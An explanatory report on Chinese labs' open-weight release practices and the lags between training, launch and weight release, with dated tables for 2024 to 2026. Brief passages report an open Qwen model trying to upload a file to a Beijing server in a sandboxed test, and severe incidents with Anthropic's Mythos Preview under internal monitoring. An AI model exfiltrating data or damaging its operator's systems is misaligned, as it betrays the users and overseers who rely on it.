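# How Chinese AI labs release open-weight models, and how soon after training

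## What a weight release is and why Chinese labs make them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download. Whoever has the weights can run or modify the model without relying on the company that made it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their strongest language models, while the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access.

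In 2025 at least one Chinese lab, by its own account, released weights within hours of finishing a model. By late 2026 several labs sold access to a new model for days or weeks before anyone outside could download it, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship, its most capable model. The delay determines how soon a new capability leaves the control of the company that built it. It also gives the company time to change its mind, which matters because nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

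### From training to a finished model

A large language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, in billions or trillions. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. When the run ends, the weights stay fixed and contain most of what the model has learned.

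This stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as a web page might. In post-training, the lab makes the model useful by training it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Richard Bian, who leads product for the Ling models at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, described this step to the newsletter Interconnects as taking an intelligent but unpolished individual and making them much better in one direction. His example was DeepSeek's V3, a general model released in December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it and released the following month.

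Post-training can run through several stages. For GLM-4.5, its flagship of July 2025, Z.ai first built three separate models and then distilled them into one by training a single model to reproduce what the three could do. Zixuan Li, the company's director of product, explained the procedure in *The Z.ai Playbook*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview from November 2025. Each stage changes the weights, so a lab can publish a model at more than one stage. Moonshot offered Kimi K2 both as a base model and in an "Instruct" version that had gone through post-training, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues note in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its DigiChina project.

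### What a download allows

Most people use a model through an app or an API, a paid interface through which other software sends requests to the provider's machines. Running the model to answer these requests is called serving, or inference. Because the provider does the serving, it receives the text that customers send and can filter the answers, raise the price, withdraw the model or close an account.

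A bank that has the weights and enough hardware can run the model in its own building, so no client records leave it. An engineer can train the model further on company documents, or train away its refusals. A third-party host, meaning a company that serves a model it did not train, can sell access in competition with the lab, as far as the licence permits. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that open-weight systems also appeal to hackers because hackers can run them locally and change their settings.

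Labs and newspapers often call these releases open source. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to this in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Unlike an open-weight release, an open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study how the developer made it, although researchers still argue about how much that requires.

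Moonshot published more about Kimi K3 than most companies do about their models. On 27 July 2026 it released the weights, a technical report and the main infrastructure behind the training run, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua does not list training data as part of the release. Developers can run K3, adapt it and read how Moonshot built it, but without the data they cannot rebuild it or check what text went into it. Landay worried that a model of unknown origin might "phone home" with its user's data. Weights cannot send data by themselves, but a model with access to tools can. The AI company Cohere said in October 2026 that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max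 without open weights* (2026).

Full openness is rare anywhere. Bian said in 2025 that he knew of only one model that met the top class of the Linux Foundation's framework for grading openness, and it came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute. He also observed that critics objected in 2024 when a lab called a weight release open source, but that a year later every lab did so and nobody complained. In a Chinese lab's announcement, "open source" therefore usually means open-weight.

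### Total and active parameters

Nearly all the large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, so each has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the smaller number it uses to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised sub-networks, the experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion of them, about 3%, for each token, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

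The total parameter count determines the size of the download and the memory a machine needs, since the model may use any of its experts for the next token. The active count determines the computation per token, and therefore much of the speed and running cost. DeepSeek-R1 had 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. M4, which MiniMax announced in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion in total and 66 billion active. M4 therefore takes about four times as much storage as R1 but uses less than twice as many parameters for each token.

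At one byte per weight, M4 would fill 2.74 terabytes, far more than any single chip can hold. Anyone may download a model of that size once its weights are out, but running it takes a rack of expensive accelerators or a third-party host that owns one. Smaller releases serve users without access to either. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, as its name indicates, has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported that Alibaba published the weights on 4 December 2026 and designed the model for local deployment. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) also presented it as a model for a user's own device.

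The design suits labs that are short of chips. Hugging Face, the American company behind the main website for sharing models, attributes the design's near-universal adoption in 2025 to cost and hardware constraints in China (*Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The same article describes a common practice in which a lab trains one very large model as a "teacher" and then distils its abilities into small ones, often of 30 billion parameters or fewer, that businesses can afford to run.

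### Three dates and two lags

Training, including post-training, ends when the lab stops changing the weights of the version it means to ship. The launch is the day customers can first use the model through the lab's app, subscription or API. The weight release is the day the public can first download the weights, usually from Hugging Face or Alibaba's ModelScope. The training-to-launch lag is the time from the end of training to the launch. The launch-to-weights lag is the time from the launch to the weight release, and is zero when both happen on the same day.

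Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat, made each kind of launch within three months. On 3 September 2026 it announced a preview of its Hy4 model (770 billion parameters, 49 billion active) as a download and a service at the same time, so there was no lag between launch and weights. On 4 November Tencent (2026) launched the finished Hy4 and promised the weights "in the coming days". They appeared sixteen days later, on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

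Some models do not have such a figure yet, and others never will. MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December 2026 and hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after internal and outside safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). Alibaba is keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max closed and has given no date for releasing them. An average over published models omits these cases, so it makes Chinese labs look faster than they are. Previews also make some launch dates slightly uncertain. A limited preview of Qwen4-Max opened on 11 November, five days before the announcement, and either date could count as the launch.

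Outsiders can see when a lab launches a model or releases its weights, but they usually depend on the lab to disclose when training ended. This makes Li's remark that Z.ai publishes "within a few hours" valuable but hard to check.

### How open release became the norm

In October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese labs rushed to respond. After the American company Meta released its open-weight Llama models in 2023, many of these labs built their early models on Llama or borrowed its architecture, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

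A lab could use an open model without publishing its own. China's AI industry was still mostly closed at the end of 2024, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026). People used open models for research and a few privacy-sensitive tasks, computing power was limited, and companies debated whether to publish their models. Alibaba and DeepSeek were already releasing weights, though some of their licences restricted commercial use. Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, kept its 2024 flagship closed.

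DeepSeek, a small lab in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model's ability and low cost startled investors so much that the chip designer Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in value of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and published a technical report within two days. Other developers could study a working method for training a model to reason, and could distil R1 into their own models without paying for a giant training run. Businesses could put it straight into their products. Hugging Face's staff also describe a change of mood among Chinese companies, which stopped asking whether they could build such systems and began asking how to build them well.

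Ant Group started its language-model lab in February 2025, inspired by DeepSeek. It released its first Ling model in April and had a trillion-parameter model by autumn. Li says Z.ai learned directly from R1 that a company could become famous by giving its model away and still earn money from its API. Z.ai published GLM-4.5 in July 2025. Moonshot, which had also kept most of its models closed, released Kimi K2 the same month.

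Baidu changed its position the most. Its chief executive had been among the strongest advocates in China for proprietary models, yet the company released its Ernie 4.5 series openly in June 2025. Baidu posted nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025. The timing fits the labs' own account that R1 persuaded them to release models openly. It also fits a simpler explanation, which Meinhardt and colleagues touch on, that the success of free models put competitive pressure on everyone else because a closed model of similar quality becomes hard to sell.

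### The labs in late 2026

Practices now vary widely among the companies that matter most for release timing. The entries for Xiaomi, Baidu and ByteDance rest mainly on Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (February 2026), and those companies may have changed their practices since. Besides models, DeepSeek has published code for serving them on Huawei's chips, according to *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

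| Lab | Kind of company | What it publishes | What it keeps closed or holds back | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Startup out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Weights of its V3 and R1 models; serving code for Huawei chips | Training data | Meinhardt and colleagues; Global Times |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | E-commerce and cloud group | Smaller models, lately Qwen4-35B-A3B | The flagship Qwen4-Max | TechNode; Stan |
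| Moonshot (Kimi) | Startup with money from Alibaba and Tencent | Kimi K2 and K3, with technical reports | Training data | Xinhua; Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Z.ai (GLM) | Startup out of Tsinghua University | GLM-4.5 and 4.6 in 2025; GLM-5.3 in August 2026 | GLM-5.3 until it had finished security reviews | Meinhardt and colleagues; Ding and Anderson |
| MiniMax | Startup with shares listed in Hong Kong | M2 in 2025; M4 promised | M4 until safety reviews end; a Cyber edition for approved security researchers only | Hugging Face; Mediasat |
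| Tencent (Hy) | Internet and games group | Hy4; video and 3D models | Some cyber functions, which it cut from Hy4 before release | TechNode; Ding and Anderson |
| Xiaomi | Phone and electronics maker | Language models of its own since 2025 | Training data | Hugging Face |
| Baidu (Ernie) | Search company | Ernie 4.5 and other models since June 2025 | Some of its flagships | Meinhardt and colleagues; Hugging Face |
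| ByteDance (Seed) | Owner of TikTok | Selected components, such as a coding model and a test dataset | The main models behind its Doubao app | Hugging Face |

Alibaba's row shows a compromise that other large companies may find attractive. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, it said smaller open versions would follow soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. It released one eighteen days later. Developers got a current Qwen model to build on, but customers who wanted the best one still had to go through Alibaba.

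### Why the labs publish

Asked why so many Chinese companies give their models away, Li told ChinaTalk that Z.ai's top priority was to contribute to academia. This claim flatters the company, and little in the record could confirm or refute it. His commercial reasons are more specific. They are also self-reported, and Li has a product to promote because he runs Z.ai's overseas API business, but they can be partly checked against other people's testimony and the labs' conduct.

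Trust is the most concrete of these reasons. Li said many American companies will not send data to a Chinese provider's API, so a Chinese lab that wants them as users has to let them run the model on their own chips or through an American host such as Fireworks. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Li and trains models at an American research institute, said he could not sign up for such an API at the enterprise level, though he uses several Chinese models in his own training work. The same problem exists inside China, where Li said some enterprises refuse to send data to any outside company, including Z.ai and Alibaba. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had integrated localised versions of DeepSeek's models.

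The refusal is far from total, though. Li also said that the United States brings in half of Z.ai's overseas revenue, through a service hosted in Singapore. The buyers are presumably individual developers and small firms, not the larger companies whose security departments reject the service. Open weights reach customers the API cannot, but Z.ai would have had some American business without them.

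Open releases can also bring in customers indirectly, by building a lab's reputation. American researchers and executives discuss new models on X, Chinese technology media report on those discussions, and Chinese enterprises take a supplier's global standing into account. A free release aimed at an American audience can therefore win paying customers in China. Without open models, Li said, Z.ai would "never have an opportunity to join this conversation". Meinhardt and colleagues, looking from outside, also report that researchers at these labs see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Some labs have gained more recognition than others. By February 2026 DeepSeek was the most followed organisation on Hugging Face and Qwen the fourth. A few months earlier, Li complained that Z.ai had only 20,000 followers on X and that many students at Tsinghua, the university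 it came from, had probably never heard of it.

The chip shortage gives Chinese labs a different kind of reason to release weights, because it makes other people's work and machines more valuable. Li estimated that nine in ten of Z.ai's small-scale experiments fail. A lab that can read about a rival's successes and failures saves scarce computing time. Bian compared the labs to ships leaving Lisbon in the age of exploration, all grateful to the captain who returns and tells them which way is wrong. In his view, a leader can keep its work private, but a latecomer does best to stay open and avoid repeating mistakes.

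Here the labs' actions match the talk. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models built on Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Lambert saw DeepSeek's architecture in Ant's first Ling model. Moonshot has published Mooncake, the system it uses to serve its models, and DeepSeek's code for Huawei chips spares other labs some of the same engineering. The labs don't need an agreement to do any of this. Hugging Face's staff say competitors end up working along similar lines because they share constraints of hardware, cost and regulation.

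Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argued in Scientific American that an open release lets a lab draw on computing capacity that others have paid for. Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, but outside hosts with their own chips could meet some of the demand. Chan thinks scarce computing power makes openness more attractive to Chinese labs, but he does not think US export controls fully explain it.

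The labs hope to recover the cost of all this later. Li's plan was to "expand the cake first" and then take a bite. But customers ask Z.ai why they should pay for a model they can download. Li's answer was better engineering, faster output, extra tools such as search, and a flat-rate subscription for programmers so they don't have to count tokens. Alibaba can give a model away and charge for the cloud it runs on. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business of their own, and Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford describe them as working with clients across other companies' clouds. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that it remained to be seen how lucrative any of this would be.

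Revenue is the motive with the weakest support, and some of the largest companies have acted as though they doubt it. Alibaba owns the most downloaded open-weight family in the world but chose to sell Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. ByteDance, which Li believes dominates the Chinese API market, releases only selected pieces of its work. Companies seem to have less reason to publish a flagship model once they have plenty of paying customers and the machines to serve them. Tencent is an exception, since it has both and still published Hy4.

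Officials have encouraged the movement, but they do not seem to have started it. Interconnect's *Chinese Open Source* describes a community that grew largely without direction from the top, and Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek appeared to have succeeded with little or no direct state support.

A lab's reasons for releasing weights also affect when it releases them. A lab that wants attention benefits from releasing quickly, and Li called the open release "the biggest event" in a model's debut, ahead of any marketing campaign. But a lab with customers queuing for its own service has a reason to wait, because nobody else can sell the model until the lab releases the weights.

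## From the end of training to a public download

Before the public can use a newly trained model, the lab has to pick a version of the weights, test it, document it, license it, upload it and make sure that common software can run it. Some of these tasks take minutes and others take weeks, but a lab can do most of the slow ones while the model is still training. This makes Z.ai's claim that it publishes within hours of finishing training more plausible.

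### The steps in a release

During training, engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and someone has to decide which one to release. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes the many stages of training behind Z.ai's flagship model of February 2026. The base model learned from 28.5 trillion tokens, partly in a separate stage that extended the amount of text it could handle at once from 4,000 tokens to 200,000. Post-training began with worked examples and continued with three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general behaviour. Throughout, the team used distillation to keep the model from losing earlier skills. Engineers can always run another round, so the end of training is partly a matter of choice.

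Labs test checkpoints throughout training, so the final evaluation partly repeats earlier tests. When the tests are automated, a lab does not need to assemble a panel of graders for each new checkpoint. In Z.ai's own coding test, for example, an AI agent opens each web application the model has built, clicks through it and decides whether every feature works. The agent agreed with human experts on 94% of a sample of 130 checks.

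The results go into a table of benchmark scores, usually with a blog post, and the full technical report can come later. GLM-5's weights were on Hugging Face by 11 February, when *GLM-5*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), noted their size. An early copy of the model's documentation on FriendliAI's *GLM 5* page listed a technical report as "coming soon", and Z.ai submitted it on 17 February, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. One set of scores in the report dates from 15 February, four days after the public could download the model.

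A model card is the documentation that accompanies a download. Z.ai's *GLM-5* model card names the MIT licence, gives the commands for starting the model in several serving programs, and links to a guide for Huawei's Ascend chips. A lab that used the same licence for its last release has little to decide at this step.

Engineers then convert the weights into a format that other people's software can read and split them into smaller files. V4-Flash, the smaller of two models DeepSeek released in April 2026, comes in 48 files. GLM-5 takes up 1.51 terabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. Uploading it would take almost three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about twenty minutes at ten gigabits per second. GLM-4.6, Z.ai's flagship at the time of Li's interview, was roughly half that size. The upload therefore fits within "a few hours", though it would take up much of that time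 on a slow connection.

Getting the model to run well on different chips takes longest. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, need new code when a model's architecture changes. Each make of chip also needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as attention. The team compressed GLM-5's expert weights to four bits each to fit the model on a single Huawei machine, and merged thirteen small preparatory operations into one to save time. Z.ai says it adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms "from the first day".

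That work depends mostly on the model's architecture and very little on the final values of its weights. Z.ai had settled GLM-5's architecture before post-training began, so a chipmaker with an early checkpoint could write and test its kernels during the months of reinforcement learning, then swap in the finished weights. Support on release day shows that somebody outside the lab had early access, but it doesn't show that the model was finished long before release.

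### "Within a few hours"

In the ChinaTalk interview of November 2025, Nathan Lambert asked Zixuan Li how long Z.ai takes to release a model once training is done, and how it weighs speed against careful validation. "Get it out fast," Li replied. "We open source it within a few hours." The Cognitive Revolution reposted the conversation as *China's AI Upstarts* with a less polished transcript, in which the phrase is "several hours".

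Li said that when training finishes, Z.ai does some evaluation and releases the model straight afterwards. It does not give early access to firms that run independent benchmarks or to LM Arena, a site where users compare and vote on anonymous answers. It also does not try to make a model famous under a codename before launch, the way Google did with its "Nano Banana" image model. Li presented this as a matter of transparency.

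Irene Zhang, another of the interviewers, asked whether Z.ai times its releases to coincide with anything, which brought up a disagreement inside the company. Li, who handles partnerships, wanted hosting companies, benchmark firms and makers of coding tools to have a week to try the model. The company thought a release needed only benchmark scores and perhaps a technical blog post. So Li told partners, some of them asleep on the other side of the world, about a new model only two or three hours before its release. He admitted that this did not give them enough time to connect to it, and offered to share their posts afterwards.

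Li is a good witness because he told the interviewers that he managed model evaluation as well as partnerships, and he was complaining about the speed at least as much as boasting of it. The plain reading of his answer is that the few hours include evaluation. But they might start only after evaluation has identified a checkpoint good enough to ship, in which case days of testing could come first. The interviewers didn't ask which he meant, and he gave no dates for any particular model.

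### What the extra week would have bought

Outside scores were the easiest thing for Z.ai to skip before release, because people can vote just as well afterward. An LM Arena ranking on launch day would have supported the company's own numbers with users' votes, but Z.ai would have had to wait for enough votes and risk a leak. Without that ranking, anyone choosing a model on launch day had to rely on the company's own table. GLM-5 later ranked first among open models in both the text and coding arenas.

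An anonymous trial gives a lab a large volume of real use, which benchmarks do not. Thousands of programmers will quickly find failed tool calls and long conversations that go off course, and the lab can fix these faults before customers encounter them in a model released under its name. The lab also gets users' prompts if they agree to logging.

Partners lost more, because a host that learns of a model three hours before its release has to find free machines and set up the software while customers are already asking for it. A poor configuration can make a good model look bad. Z.ai may benefit commercially, though Li did not mention this, because its own service is the easiest place to try the model in its first hours if the hosts aren't ready.

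Z.ai also gave outsiders no chance to look for dangerous abilities while it could still withhold the weights. Scores and integrations can be added after release, but a warning at that point comes too late. Li did not say whether the "some evaluation" covered misuse. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that few people at Z.ai were working on users' emotional dependence on chatbots because its models first had to catch up with models like GPT-5. Putting capability first was defensible in late 2025 for a company some way behind the frontier, at least if weaker models can do less harm. It became harder to defend as the models improved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August 2026 Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk.

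### How far the claim holds

Z.ai's practice changed within three months. On 6 February 2026, a free model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models. OpenRouter's *Pony Alpha* (2026) page now identifies it as an early testing version of GLM-5. Kilo, the coding tool whose chief executive Li had named among his late-night contacts, also offered it. Kilo told users that it could not name the lab, and that the provider would log their prompts and might use them to improve the model. Pony Alpha processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to a Hugging Face article, *China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5 five days after Pony Alpha appeared.

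Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on August 26, after developers had used it for a week under the name Ox Alpha, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). The codenamed launch gave Li roughly the week he wanted, although he had said Z.ai did not do such launches.

These trials do not strictly contradict Li, because the last change to the weights may still have come within hours of release. OpenRouter described Pony Alpha as an early version, which suggests that Z.ai kept adjusting the model during the test. But a version good enough for public use existed at least five days before the weights came out. Li's answer is best read as a description of Z.ai in 2025, when the company was less known and had more to gain from surprise.

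AI developers normally show a major model to Nvidia and AMD before launch so that it runs efficiently on their chips, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026). Two sources told Reuters in February that DeepSeek had not done this with V4 and had instead given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks. DeepSeek and Huawei did not comment. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies thought withholding the model would do Nvidia and AMD little harm, partly because AI coding tools have cut the time needed to tune software for a chip "from months to weeks".

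The Reuters story appeared on 25 February, and customers could use V4 from 23 April, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). DeepSeek had therefore shared some version of the model at least eight weeks before the launch, far longer than "a few hours". As with Pony Alpha, the chipmakers may have had an unfinished checkpoint. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which ChinaTalk translates, blamed V4's lateness on a serious training failure in mid-2025, the effort of moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and disagreement within the lab. All of these would have delayed the end of training without lengthening the wait after it.

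The head start was visible on release day. According to the newsletter China AI Dispatch's *The Stack*, Huawei demonstrated V4 in a live stream within hours, and a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had V4-Flash running on eight makes of chip, seven of them Chinese, in under a day. DeepSeek had published the expert weights in a four-bit format that most Chinese chips cannot compute with, so the Beijing team converted them to sixteen bits, which quadrupled the memory those weights needed. The timing is somewhat uncertain, because the newsletter and ChinaTalk give different licences and release days for V4. It is also unclear whether the Beijing team had early access to the model.

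Getting a model to run well can take far longer on chips that nobody prepared for. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) records an effort to run the model correctly and fast on AMD's older MI250 accelerators. Engineers were still working on it in mid-September, almost five months after the weights came out. People who already own MI250s can use them to run a large model cheaply, but they had to wait beyond the public download to do so.

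Z.ai in 2025 and DeepSeek in 2026 may well mark the two ends of a range. A small lab with a familiar architecture can publish almost at once, but a lab that changes its architecture and wants the model to run on new domestic chips has to bring in outsiders weeks before release, regardless of how soon it publishes the final checkpoint.

### Why the end of training is hard to date

Hugging Face records when a lab creates a repository, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* page uses that record to confirm that GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. There is no such public record for the last training step. Technical reports often give the number of tokens in each stage, but readers can't work out a date from that without also knowing when the run began, how many chips it used and how often it failed.

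Researchers who track releases tend not to record when training ended. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of holding back open weights, recommends recording when each model is announced, when hosted access begins, when the weights are released, and when a given type of user can actually deploy it. The last date is useful because some users, such as owners of MI250 GPUs, may not be able to run a model as soon as its weights are public. But the record would start with the announcement, so it wouldn't show how long a model stayed in the lab after training.

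A model's knowledge cutoff, the latest date its training data covers, can fall well before the end of training. Some companies publish a cutoff, and researchers can estimate one by asking the model about dated events, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) does for dozens of models. DeepSeek states no cutoff, and the benchmark puts it at July 2024 for both V3-0324 and the later V3.1. DeepSeek released V3.1 thirteen months after that date, in August 2025. It continued to train and release new versions in the meantime, so the gap does not show how long it held a finished model.

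A model's knowledge cutoff reflects when the lab stopped collecting text for pre-training. Pre-training can continue for months after that, and post-training can then teach the model to write code or use tools without necessarily adding more recent knowledge. A lab can also post-train the same base model several times. SemiAnalysis notes that Z.ai attributes every gain in GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, to post-training on the base model it had used for GLM-5.2 in June. The two models could have the same cutoff even though their training ended at different times.

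A model's training cannot have ended before its cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data, or after its release. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which tests whether models can judge research papers, uses release dates because cutoffs were not available for all of its models. It treats papers published after a model's release as certain to be new to that model. For V3.1, the cutoff and the release are thirteen months apart, which is too wide a range to test a claim that the model was released within hours of the end of training.

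### The wait at American labs

OpenAI's GPT-4 is the classic example of a long wait between training and release. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing the model in March 2023. "Iteration" implies that the model kept changing, so some of those six months would count as training under a strict definition.

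The same difficulty affects a much better documented case from 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, says staff first received an early version for internal use on 24 February. Anthropic was worried about the model's abilities, so it first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. The card is dated 7 April, when Anthropic gave the model to a small group of partners for defensive security work, six weeks after internal use began. The time from the end of training to this restricted launch was probably shorter, since staff received an early version on 24 February and most of the card's results come from the final one.

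The most worrying behaviour emerged only after the 24-hour review, in the weeks when staff were using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested it for dangerous abilities. Anthropic decided against a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems by itself. A lab that publishes weights within hours has no comparable period to find and act on such a problem.

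Anthropic released a model of this class to general users on 9 June, fifteen weeks after it first used Mythos Preview internally. This newer model came in two forms with identical weights. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers, which are programs that screen for requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Trusted partners got Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how its own staff, the UK's AI Security Institute and participants in a public bounty programme tried to break the cyber safeguards.

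Anthropic's classifiers run alongside the model on Anthropic's servers. An open-weight lab could build the same thing for its API, but people who download the model can leave it out. Some of the work that delays a closed model would therefore be wasted on an open one, which suggests a reason for the difference that has little to do with how careful each company is. Pre-release testing would still be useful for an open model, and Z.ai's 2025 procedure compares less well on that point.

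The dates alone don't show how much of Anthropic's six weeks went to safety testing, product work or finding enough chips. The evidence is strongest for safety, which determined who could use Mythos Preview at all. The time needed for product work is harder to estimate, though Li thought a week would be enough for Z.ai's partners. Chip supply seems to affect the terms of a launch more than its date. In April, DeepSeek was so short of advanced chips that it warned customers of limited throughput on V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, but it still launched the model and said the price should fall once Huawei shipped more hardware.

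One company's most alarming model also does not represent the whole American industry well. An updated version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among other models that their makers appear to have used internally before release, but it does not give the length of that use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what companies should reveal about such use. They want developers to report the capabilities of internal models, how staff use them and what safeguards apply.

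Longer training runs may offset some of the time Chinese labs save by releasing models quickly. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert told Shao that when he visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, one described a pre-training run so long that it astonished him. He said most American companies avoid big runs of more than a few months because a failure would waste too much time. He attributed the difference to computing power, since a lab with a smaller cluster needs longer to process the same text. By the time training ends, such a lab has already spent weeks or months longer than its rivals, so it has good reason to avoid further delay.

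While an American lab waits to release a model, its own engineers and researchers can use it, and that alone may make some of the wait worthwhile. Of twenty AI researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected labs to keep models capable of doing AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected labs to release them to the public.

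## How long the weights have followed the launch

In 2025, the leading Chinese labs normally released a new model's weights on the same day they launched it as a service. Between July and November 2026, five flagship models were available only as a service for between eleven and about twenty-three days before the labs released their weights. Two more flagships still had no release date for their weights in late November. The labs still released the weights of smaller models on launch day.

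### Launches and weight releases, 2024 to 2026

The table covers general-purpose language models with more than 250 billion parameters. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives the launch date of each DeepSeek model, but not the date its weights appeared. Many of the other dates come from Willison (2026), who tries new models as they come out and notes whether the weights are on Hugging Face yet. Some come from news reports, including Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* and Park's *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (2026). The table omits MiniMax's M series and Xiaomi's MiMo models because they lack firm dates for both the launch and the weights release.

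| Model | Launch | Weights | Lag in days | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | With the launch | 0 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | With the launch | 0 | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | With the launch | 0 | Willison |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | With the launch | 0 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | With the launch | 0 | Willison |
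| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 1 Dec | 0 | Willison |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 27 Jan | 0 | Willison |
| GLM-5 | 11 Feb | 11 Feb | 0 | Willison |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 17 Feb | 17 Feb | 0 | Willison |
| GLM-5.1 | By early April | 7 April | Above 0, length unknown | Willison |
| DeepSeek V4 preview | 24 April | 24 April | 0 | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May | Not released | None | Willison |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 June | 3 | Willison |
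| Hy3 | 6 July | 6 July | 0 | Willison |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 | Willison |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 20 July (preview) | 12 Aug | 23 | Willison; Park |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731 | 31 July | 31 July | 0 | Willison |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813 | 13 Aug | Mid-August | Probably under 5 | Willison |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug | 28 Aug | 14 | Xataka |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25 Aug | 25 Aug | 0 | Park |
| Hy4 preview | 29 Aug | 29 Aug | 0 | Willison |
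| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 Sept | 10 Sept | 0 | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 Oct | 4 Nov | 12 | Metro Libre |
| Hy4 | 4 Nov | 20 Nov | 16 | TechNode |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 Nov | Not released | None yet | Stan |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 Nov | Not released | None yet | Willison |

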